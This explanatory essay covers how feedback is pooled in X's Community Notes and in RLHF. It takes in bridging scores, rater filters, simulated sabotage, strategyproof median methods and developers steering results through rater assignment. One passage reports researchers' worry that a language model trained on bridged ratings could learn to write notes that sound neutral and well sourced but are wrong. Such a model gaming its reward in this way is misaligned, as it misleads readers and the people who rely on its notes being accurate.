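For note B, the model predicts a rating of 0.17 + 0.31 + 0.5 × 0.77, or about 0.86, from the first camp, and only 0.09 from the second camp, which has not rated it. More support from the first camp would not be enough to publish the note, since even 1,000 favourable ratings would raise its helpfulness only to 0.37. Support from raters nearer the middle raises helpfulness more, because viewpoint explains less of that support.

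### Viewpoints without political labels

Unlike NUTMEG, Community Notes needs no information about which group each rater belongs to. It starts with only a table of who rated which note and how.

Suppose Ann and Ben find notes 1 and 2 helpful but not notes 3 and 4, while Carla and Dev think the opposite. Every note has two favourable and two unfavourable ratings, and every rater approved of two notes, so differences in the notes' helpfulness or the raters' leniency cannot explain the pattern. The model can fit the ratings by giving positive viewpoint scores to Ann, Ben and notes 1 and 2, and negative scores to Carla, Dev and notes 3 and 4. Reversing all the signs would work equally well, so the scores do not show which side is left-wing or right-wing.

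The divide the model found among American users had a lot to do with party politics. Wojcik and colleagues surveyed Twitter users who were not contributors and compared notes chosen by the model with those chosen by the old 84% rule. Democrats found the model's notes more helpful by about three percentage points, and Republicans by about ten.

A vote has little effect on a note's score if the model can predict it from the rater's viewpoint. The retired nurse votes down every note in favour of vaccines, so after a while the model's estimate of her viewpoint would predict those votes. They would still be included, but they would change the scores much less than a vote against her usual side. If she called one of those notes helpful, that would be strong evidence for it.

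This only works if the nurse's opinion follows the main divide between raters, because the model gives each person a single viewpoint. Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second, which reduced the prediction error only slightly, from 0.076 to 0.073. If distrust of vaccines is spread across both sides of that divide, the model cannot account for it, and the nurse looks like an erratic rater. In the EU, a chatbot company that copied the method would still face the legal limits on political profiling.

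### The filter that still removes raters

Community Notes does not rely on modelling alone. After a first round of scoring, it removes raters who often differ from the results and then fits the model again without them. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, from X's guide for contributors, gives the formula:

rater score = (s − 10h) / t

Here t is the number of a person's ratings that qualify for the test, and s is how many of those matched the note's final status. A rating qualifies only if the note's final status was helpful or not helpful, and the person rated it within 48 hours and before that status was known. This prevents people from improving their score by copying old decisions. Finally, h is the number of notes the person called helpful although other raters overwhelmingly considered them abusive.

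Contributors need a score of at least 0.66 for their ratings to count in the second round. Someone with 30 qualifying ratings, 21 of which matched, scores 0.70. If that person had also called one abusive note helpful, the score would be (21 − 10) / 30, or 0.37, and X would ignore all of their ratings in that round. In the 2022 data, this filter and a similar one for people who write poor notes removed about half of the raters, some of them only because they had no qualifying ratings.

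The filter is fairer to partisans than one based on a majority, because they only have to accept the notes that both camps accept. But the nurse would fail the filter if notes about vaccines often won support from both camps and made up more than about a third of her qualifying ratings. She would lose her influence on every other subject too.

Since September 2022, contributors have also had a "rating impact" score, which rises when they agree with the final status of notes and falls when they don't. New contributors must reach a minimum score before they can write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found signs that this rule made people conform. It used X's public data to compare the months before and after October 2022. The share of raters in the smaller camp fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and the viewpoints of those who remained moved closer to zero. Controversial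 notes also made up a smaller share of the ratings from this camp, a fall of 7.5 percentage points relative to the change among other raters.

These people may have been hiding their opinions to protect their scores, but the timing makes it hard to be sure. X relaxed its definition of a helpful note around the same time, and Elon Musk bought the company that October, which could have changed who took part and what they rated.

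Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by their consistency instead of their agreement with the result. Their method fits the model once, measures how far each person's ratings typically fall from its predictions, and weights that person by 1/σ², where σ is the typical distance. A rater whose votes are usually within 0.2 of the prediction would count four times as much as one whose votes are usually within 0.4. Dissenters keep their influence if their dissent is predictable. On data from 2023 and 2024, the method's average error in predicting the next week's ratings was 5.7% lower than the standard model's. However, predicting votes better does not necessarily produce better notes, and a campaigner who always votes for one side would get a high weight because their votes are very predictable.

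### Simulated campaigns

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests the model against bad-faith voting by running X's published code on simulated ratings. The simulation had 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, and each note was given a true helpfulness and viewpoint for the code to estimate. The simulated raters behaved as the model assumes real ones do, and the number of ratings per note and per rater followed the pattern in X's data. Because the researchers had set the true values themselves, they could count the model's mistakes exactly, which nobody can do with real notes.

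They then turned some raters into saboteurs, who voted honestly on poor notes but voted down those good enough to publish. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, even without coordinating, the system published only unhelpful notes.

The rater filter caught most saboteurs while they made up less than about 10% of raters, but it stopped working at the same point as the rest of the system. Truong and colleagues explain that the saboteurs had by then shifted the consensus, so the filter no longer flagged them as unusual. Meta's filters for BlenderBot 3 have the same weakness, but trolls would need to be a majority to exploit it. Far fewer saboteurs are enough on Community Notes, perhaps because they only have to keep good notes below a high threshold. A note stuck at "needs more ratings" does not count toward anyone's rater score, so the people who blocked it are not penalized.

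In other simulations, the saboteurs worked together and voted down good notes from one side only. When they made up about 20% of raters, none of that side's helpful notes appeared, while the other side's were unaffected. If the honest raters were polarised or chose notes according to viewpoint, saboteurs could block nearly all of the targeted notes with as few as 5% of raters. A sharp fall in one side's published notes would be a warning sign, but X would need a reliable way to tell which side each note was on, and the model's own estimates become less accurate during an attack.

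Even when all raters were honest, over 40% of helpful notes went unpublished in most conditions, and 30–40% in the most favourable ones. A lack of ratings was probably a major cause. In a smaller test where 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the model missed only 1.3% of the helpful ones.

These percentages come from simulations, so they are not forecasts for X. The simulated saboteurs knew each note's true quality, which real ones would have to guess. X's data from June 2025 include about 1.15 million raters, so 12% of them would be 138,000 people. But a real campaign can target a single note, whereas the simulated saboteurs rated notes from the whole collection.

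Some people have tried to change a note's status by organizing votes. Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel called Shadow of Ezra, with more than 160,000 subscribers, which had made a false claim on X about Jacqueline Kennedy. A note correcting the claim reached helpful status in about three hours. The channel asked its subscribers to rate the note as not helpful, and about a day later the note went back to "needs more ratings". Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center found at least twenty more such appeals by this channel and one other. They could not show that subscribers' votes changed the result, since notes can also lose their status through normal rating.

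### Why so few notes appear

More than 90% of Community Notes submitted on X never appear publicly, according to a study reported by Fortune (2025). One account that looked automated had submitted over 43,000 notes about cryptocurrency scams, and only 3.1% of them were published.

Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows that the penalty on helpfulness is partly responsible. It has the same effect as giving every note about nine extra ratings that show no support. For a note with k real ratings, the score is

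helpfulness = average support × k / (k + 9)

where average support is what remains of the ratings after subtracting μ, leniency and the effect of viewpoint. A note with an average support of 0.5 needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40. With ten ratings, it would need an average of 0.76. The threshold is therefore a test of how many people have rated a note as well as of how much they liked it.

It can also make a favourable vote lower a note's score. Suppose the note with 36 ratings has just reached 0.40, and a rater of average leniency with a viewpoint of zero calls it somewhat helpful. That vote counts as support of only 0.5 − 0.17, or 0.33, so the score drops below 0.399 and X withdraws the note.

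Laprevotte found 529,847 notes that passed all the main checks except the helpfulness threshold. About a third would have passed that too with enough further ratings like the ones they already had. Most will never get them, since 69% of the older notes in this group received no more ratings from eligible raters after the first three days.

Laprevotte proposes publishing notes by precedent. The rule keeps X's estimates of each rater's leniency and side, but compares a new note's ratings with those of notes that X has already published. Within each of the two camps, it measures the strength of support, the strength of opposition, the number of raters, and the number of raters with strong viewpoints. To qualify, a note must do at least as well as five earlier published notes on all eight measures. It must also have a minimum amount of support, and no rejected note may have done as well or better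 on every measure. The note must pass all these tests again with one strongly negative rating added to either camp.

Laprevotte replayed X's records of 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026 in chronological order. X had published 91,670 of them, or 11%. The new rule would have published 105,019, including about three quarters of the notes X published and 35,945 that X did not. On notes that both systems published, the new rule was faster by a median of 0.9 hours.

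To judge quality, Laprevotte used ratings from people X had shown notes at random, because they are less likely to have sought out a subject they care about. These raters found the rule's additional notes helpful 85.8% of the time, about the same as the 86.5% for notes that only X had published, but below the 90.8% for all of X's published notes. If the rule waited two weeks, when X normally makes a note's status permanent, it would add only 22,351 notes, but these were rated as helpful as X's own.

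The rule would make it harder to suppress notes and easier to promote them. In Laprevotte's attack tests, one established account could block 24.4% of the notes it targeted under X's system, but only 5.6% if X used the new rule alongside its own. Five accounts working together could get 17.7% of their chosen notes published, up from 4.0%. The replay also cannot show how people would have voted if more notes had been visible.

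### A correct view that one camp rejects

Bridging gives credit to notes rated well by people who usually disagree with each other, but it does not test whether a note is true. Suppose 100 people from the two camps in the earlier example rate two notes that contradict each other. The 80 in the larger camp call the first note helpful and the second unhelpful, and the 20 in the smaller camp do the opposite. The first note gets a helpfulness score of 0.32 and the second 0.26. The scores are close even though the first note has four times as many supporters, and X would publish neither note.

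The smaller camp can therefore block the larger one almost as easily as the larger can block it. If the smaller camp is right, this stops the larger camp from attaching a false note to a post, which simple voting would allow. But the smaller camp's correct note stays hidden too, so readers see the post without a correction.

The notes X publishes are usually accurate. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. But X also leaves many accurate notes unpublished. Truong and colleagues cite a study in which 74% of misleading posts that had accurate notes never displayed them. Some of those notes probably had no ratings, so one camp's opposition doesn't explain all of the missing notes.

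A minority with good evidence can still succeed by persuading a few opponents, whose approval counts for a lot because the model does not predict it. This rewards clear sources and neutral wording. But accounts in carefully chosen positions can fake agreement between the camps, according to a 2026 study by Selvam and colleagues that Laprevotte cites. For example, some members of a group could build up a record of voting with the other side, then use their accounts to approve the group's own notes.

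### Training language models on bridged ratings

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), by X's Community Notes team and several academics, proposes using these ratings to train language models, an approach it calls reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different types of user would rate a note, then combine the predictions into the note's expected helpfulness score. The language model would be rewarded for notes with high scores, and a note that pleased only one camp would not score highly.

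Li and colleagues warn that a model trained this way might learn to write notes that sound neutral and well sourced but are wrong. It might also settle on one bland, inoffensive style. They suggest rewarding novelty as well as a high predicted score.

X has since started using a model trained on Community Notes data. Miller and colleagues, who work on the feature, describe an automated system that drafts notes with the standard Grok 4.20 and with CN Grok, a version trained further on this data. Each writes up to three notes about a post, and another model, trained on past ratings and outcomes, picks the best one from each. Further models reject weak drafts, and one monitors the ratings after submission and deletes notes that are unlikely to succeed. Human contributors still decide which notes appear.

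In June 2026, this system wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that reached helpful status, while using 22% of contributors' ratings. It therefore needed about a quarter as many ratings per published note as other writers did. The R Street Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, found a similar difference for AI writers in general, who needed 304 ratings per successful note, compared with 908 for human writers.

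These results show that a system built around bridged ratings can write notes that both camps accept. They do not show how much of the success comes from CN Grok's training, because choosing suitable posts, discarding weak drafts and deleting failing notes also raise the success rate. Notes that both camps accept may still be inaccurate, which was Li and colleagues' first worry.

Since February 2026, X has also had Grok draft "collaborative notes" and rewrite them in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions, without retraining the model. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied all 19,146 versions of these notes up to early May. Revision generally raised the helpfulness score, especially when people had challenged a draft's main claim. Grok often adopted factual corrections but rarely opinions about whether a post needed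 a note.

Even so, collaborative notes reached helpful status less often than notes written by people or AI alone. De and colleagues identify a shortage of ratings as a major reason. The comparison is also uneven because collaborative notes mostly concern posts that nobody else has written notes on, and those posts may be harder to correct or less widely seen.

To train a general chatbot this way, a developer would need raters who had voted on enough of the same answers to infer their viewpoints. The developer would probably have to pay a panel to rate a shared set of answers, then train a reward model to predict how each camp would react to new ones. If a campaign voted as a bloc, its votes would mostly reveal its viewpoint, and a slanted answer would still need support from the other camp to score well.

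An agenda-driven group could still lower the score of an accurate answer by opposing it. On X, the post would then have no note. But a chatbot has to give an answer, and training would favour whichever one both camps disliked least. On a question about vaccines, that might be a vague answer that leaves out the risk of the disease. Developers would do better to use trusted labels for questions with a known answer, and keep bridging for questions of value or tone.

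## A training method that limits what exaggeration can gain

Suppose five raters are deciding how detailed a chatbot's answers should be, on a scale from 0 to 20. They want settings of 4, 5, 5, 6 and 8, and each wants the result to be as close as possible to their own. If the developer takes the average, the result is 5.6, but the rater who wants 8 can move it to exactly 8 by reporting 20. If the developer takes the median, the middle value when the reports are in order, the result is 5 whatever that rater reports.

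A method of combining feedback is strategyproof if no rater can get a result they like better by misreporting, whatever the other raters do. In this example, the median is strategyproof but the average is not. With a strategyproof method, the developer does not have to judge raters' motives or estimate which side each rater is on, which bridging requires.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask whether RLHF can have this property. In their model, raters compare pairs of answers, and each rater gives a certain weight to each feature of an answer, such as detail or warmth. An answer's value to a rater is the amount of each feature times its weight, added up. The developer wants the model with the highest average value to all the raters. A method is strategyproof if, for every rater i,

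E[Uᵢ(honest votes, others' votes)] ≥ E[Uᵢ(dishonest votes, others' votes)]

Here Uᵢ is how much rater i really values the resulting model, and E is the average over the randomness in people's votes. The inequality must hold for any votes by the others and any preferences that rater i might pretend to have. If lying can gain a rater at most a small amount ε, the method is ε-strategyproof.

Raters who can only choose between two answers can still exaggerate, even though they cannot enter an extreme score such as 20. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater who values the shorter of two answers 0.4 points more will choose it about 60% of the time. If that rater chose it 95% of the time instead, they would appear to value it about 3 points more.

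A vote is honest here if it reflects what the voter wants the model to do. The man with a grudge against his former employer wants the chatbot to disparage the firm's products, so his votes against correct answers are honest in this sense, even though they don't reflect how good he thinks the answers are. A strategyproof method would keep him from gaining by exaggerating, but it would still count his preference.

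### How much one rater can change

Kleine Buening and colleagues first show that two existing methods are not strategyproof. One is designed to maximize the model's total value to the raters, and the other to maximize its value to the worst-off rater.

In their example for the first method, one rater cares only about one feature (here called detail) and a second rater only about another (warmth). Answer A has 0.5 of each, while answer B has 0.75 of detail and no warmth. If both raters are honest, A has a total value of 1 and B of 0.75, so the model learns to give A. But if the first rater votes as though warmth bothered him as much as detail pleased him, A's apparent total falls to 0.5, below B's 0.75, and the model learns to give B. His own benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other rater's falls from 0.5 to 0.

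One rater can do far more damage by pretending to care about something that matters to nobody. In a simplified version of another of their examples, answer A is worth 10 to each of four raters and nothing to the fifth. Answer B is worth 0.1 to the fifth rater and nothing to the others, but it contains many semicolons. If the fifth rater votes as though only semicolons mattered, B can appear to be worth more than 40. The model then learns to give B, and the real total benefit falls from 40 to 0.1.

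Exaggeration works here only because the other four raters have mild preferences compared with the strongest one the method accepts. Among 10,000 raters, it could work for a single person only if everybody else cared very little or were almost evenly divided.

Standard RLHF can also give raters a reason to misreport. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), RLHF implicitly works like a Borda count when raters differ in ways that the reward model's inputs don't capture. In a Borda count, an option earns a point for each alternative that a voter ranks below it, so voters can help their favourite by ranking its closest rival last.

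### The price of a fully strategyproof method

Removing every incentive to lie can greatly reduce the chosen answer's total value to the raters. Suppose five raters each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that rater and almost nothing to the others. They all have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each of them. The developer should choose that shared answer, for a total value of 4.95.

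No strategyproof method can reliably do so. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and its extension to rules that use chance show that, if voters may rank three or more options in any order, a strategyproof voting rule must let one voter decide (possibly one picked at random), restrict the result to two options fixed in advance, or mix these approaches. Letting one rater decide produces a total of about 1, roughly a fifth of what was possible. Fixing two options in advance does badly whenever nobody wants either.

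Kleine Buening and colleagues use this theorem to prove that, with k raters, any strategyproof RLHF method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit in the worst case. The worst-case loss is therefore at least 80% of that benefit with five raters and 99% with 100. Collecting more votes does not help, because this limit holds even if the developer knows everyone's reported preferences exactly.

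*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies a strategyproof method that in effect picks a rater at random for each question and follows that person's choice. The paper proves that the method's loss has no limit in the worst case, which arises when a small group feels strongly about something and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite. On people's real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, however, the method lost only a limited part of the possible benefit. Under both this method and ordinary RLHF, some of the 2,387 people who had rated the chatbot answers ended up worse off than if the model had chosen at random.

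Wojtowicz and colleagues also found conditions under which ordinary RLHF is strategyproof. The raters must be perfectly consistent, the training questions must match those that users ask later, and the model must answer in proportion to the votes instead of always giving the most popular answer. Each vote then adds a fixed amount of support, so raters gain nothing by exaggerating. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead assume that the developer looks for the single best model, which restores the incentive to exaggerate. Real chatbot training probably falls between these two cases, since it favours high-scoring answers without making the model give them every time.

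### How the median algorithm works

To avoid the worst case, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the model can adjust each feature independently. For example, it must be able to give a detailed or a brief answer, and to make either one warm or cold. This assumption rules out the example in which the more detailed answer had no warmth.

Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps:

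1. For each rater, find the feature weights that make that person's votes most probable. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE.
2. Put a margin of error around each estimate, which is smaller for people who have made more comparisons.
3. For each feature, take the median of the raters' weights. Because the weights are uncertain, this gives a range of possible medians.
4. Choose the model that does best if the true medians are the least favourable ones in that range.

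Suppose the five raters' weights for warmth are −0.5, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 3. The median is 0.4, so the model should be as warm as possible. If the last rater pretends to have a weight of 30, the median is still 0.4. If the possible medians run from −0.1 to 0.5, the cautious choice is to make the model neither warm nor cold.

If the developer knew everyone's weights exactly, this algorithm would be fully strategyproof. With weights estimated from votes, a rater may still gain a little by overstating a preference, so that an estimation error does not make a weak liking look like a dislike. The most that a rater can gain is proportional to

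κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where n is the number of comparisons each rater makes, d is the number of features, k is the number of raters and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The factor κ is larger when the rater's comparisons reveal little about some of the models that training could produce. With four times as many comparisons, the possible gain halves. Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that this remaining exaggeration does not weaken their guarantee on the quality of the model, because it never pays to reverse one's real preference.

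Leaving out constants, logarithms and the quality of the comparisons, the algorithm's loss compared with the best possible model is at most about

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

The first term shrinks as more raters join, but the second grows. Going from 100 to 400 raters would halve the first term, but each rater would have to make 16 times as many comparisons to keep the second constant. The algorithm would therefore suit a paid panel much better than ordinary users, most of whom vote too rarely for a developer to estimate their preferences. The March 2025 text contains proofs but no experiments, so it doesn't show how many comparisons a real language model would need.

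### Fake accounts, alliances and strong feelings

The median limits what one account can gain by exaggerating, but one person can open several accounts. In the first example, the rater who wants 8 could add four fake accounts that also report 8. Five of the nine reports would then be 8, and so would the median. The developer would still need to detect duplicate accounts, and the median would not stop a seller who pays two hundred real people to vote.

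An organised group can also gain by lying together. Hao and Duan (2026) note in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* that the median prevents this on a single scale, a result they trace to the economist Hervé Moulin. But a chatbot has many features, so allies can trade votes across them.

Suppose one rater wants the chatbot to promote a politician, another a company and a third a diet. Each gives their own cause a weight of 3 and the other two −1 each. Two other raters give all three causes −2. If everyone votes honestly, four out of five oppose each cause, so the chatbot avoids all three. If the three allies agree to support one another's causes, each cause gets three votes out of five, and the chatbot promotes them all. Counting promotion as +1 and avoidance as −1, each ally's benefit rises from −1 to 1, while each outsider's falls from 6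 to −6. The definition of strategyproofness that Kleine Buening and colleagues use covers only one rater lying alone, so it does not exclude this.

The median can also override a minority with a strong and genuine interest. Suppose three raters slightly like jokes in answers about serious illness, with a weight of 0.1 each, and two find them very upsetting, with a weight of −5 each. The median is 0.1, so the model learns to joke, even though the five weights add up to −9.7. The algorithm ignores how strongly the two raters feel because it cannot distinguish strong feelings from exaggerated ones.

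Adding raters would not necessarily solve this. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the median weight gets closer to the average as more raters join, and they use this to prove that the algorithm approaches the best possible model. This happens when opinions spread evenly on both sides of the average. If 60% of raters slightly liked the jokes and 40% hated them as much as in the example, the average would be about −1.9 but the median would stay at 0.1, however many raters there were.

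Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a way to protect such a minority. The developer sets a minimum benefit for every person, then gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. On the chatbot ratings, this kept everyone at or above the minimum but reduced the average benefit. The method also gives raters a reason to overstate how much an answer would hurt them, which is the problem the median was meant to solve.

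### Capping each person's influence

A strategyproof method may still give one person a lot of influence. Suppose 500,000 people want a setting of 0 and 500,000 want 10. Any value from 0 to 10 is a median, but if one more person asks for 10, the only median is 10. That person has no reason to lie, but their one vote determines the result. A campaign with a few fake accounts could do the same on any evenly divided subject.

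*Robust Sparse Voting* (2022) proposes a different requirement, that removing one voter should never change the result by more than a fixed amount. It proves that neither the average nor the median meets this requirement. One simple rule that does starts from a default of 5 and lets each person move the result by at most 0.1 towards the setting they want. If 500,000 people each move it down by 0.1 and 500,001 each move it up by 0.1, the result is 5.1. Exaggeration is useless because a report of 20 moves the result no further than a report of 10.

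The cap also limits raters' influence when they all agree. If all five raters wanted 8, this rule would give them only 5.5. The developer could raise the cap, but that would also give a manipulator more influence.

Fifty fake accounts could still move the result by 5. *Solidago* (2022), the scoring system for a website called Tournesol where volunteers compare videos, assigns each contributor a voting right and limits their influence in proportion to it. If a chatbot company gave each unverified account a fiftieth of a full voting right, fifty of them together could move the result no further than one verified person. Honest users who did not want to verify their identity would also lose most of their influence, but the company would not have to exclude them.

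### Rewarding accurate reports

When a right answer exists, the median wastes expertise. If one rater in five always knows the answer, the other four can still determine the result. Hao and Duan therefore let each rater's influence depend on past accuracy. They study services such as navigation apps, where people report how likely it is that a road is congested, and sensors later show whether it was. After each round, the service updates every rater's weight:

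new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

The number α sets how quickly inaccurate raters lose influence. Suppose a driver thinks there is a 60% chance of congestion. If she reports 0.6, her expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24. If she claims certainty by reporting 1, it is 0.4. She therefore expects to lose the least influence by reporting honestly. In Hao and Duan's experiments, the probability that their method chose the most accurate rater started equal to every other rater's and rose to over 90%.

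They also prove that methods similar to MACE and latent class analysis reward dishonesty, because raters can look reliable by copying the majority.

Hao and Duan assume that raters want to keep as much influence as possible over time. As with Facebook's score, a campaigner could instead build up influence with honest reports and then use it to push one important lie.

*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a measure of reliability that needs no outside check. Users compare answers from two models, one known to be stronger, and their choices help determine how much their votes count. This could identify careless users, but it could miss a campaigner who chooses the better answer on every subject except the one they are campaigning about.

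Payments can also encourage honesty. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun et al. (2025) develop payment rules under which truthful reporting remains approximately the best choice even when the reports contain errors. For subjective questions, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older methods such as Bayesian truth serum, which pays people more for answers that are more common than the group predicted. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical for many real uses. Someone with a large stake in the result may also be willing to give up the money.

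### Choosing who rates what

These methods all aim to keep raters honest, but the developer can also manipulate the result. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) steered models by choosing which people rated which answers, even though every rating was honest. Suppose Alice tends to call answers about health unsafe, and Bob does the same with politics. The developer gets more "unsafe" ratings by giving the health answers to Alice and the politics answers to Bob than by doing the reverse.

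Liu and colleagues tested this on 104 raters from DICES-350. Each person rated three answers and each answer had three raters, with the balance of men and women fixed. When the researchers used past ratings to assign raters, the resulting model classified 72% of new answers as unsafe, compared with 16% when they assigned raters without them. The effect was much smaller with a different selection of answers, where the figures were 5% and 0%.

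Another experiment used 48 people's ratings of how dangerous road scenes looked in videos. The researchers could shift a model's ratings up or down by about 3.5 points on a 100-point scale. Setting some of the rater assignments by a public rule that ignored past ratings narrowed the gap between the model shifted up and the model shifted down, without reducing the number of ratings anyone gave. Publishing such a rule would let outsiders check that a developer had not chosen raters for the answers it expected from them.
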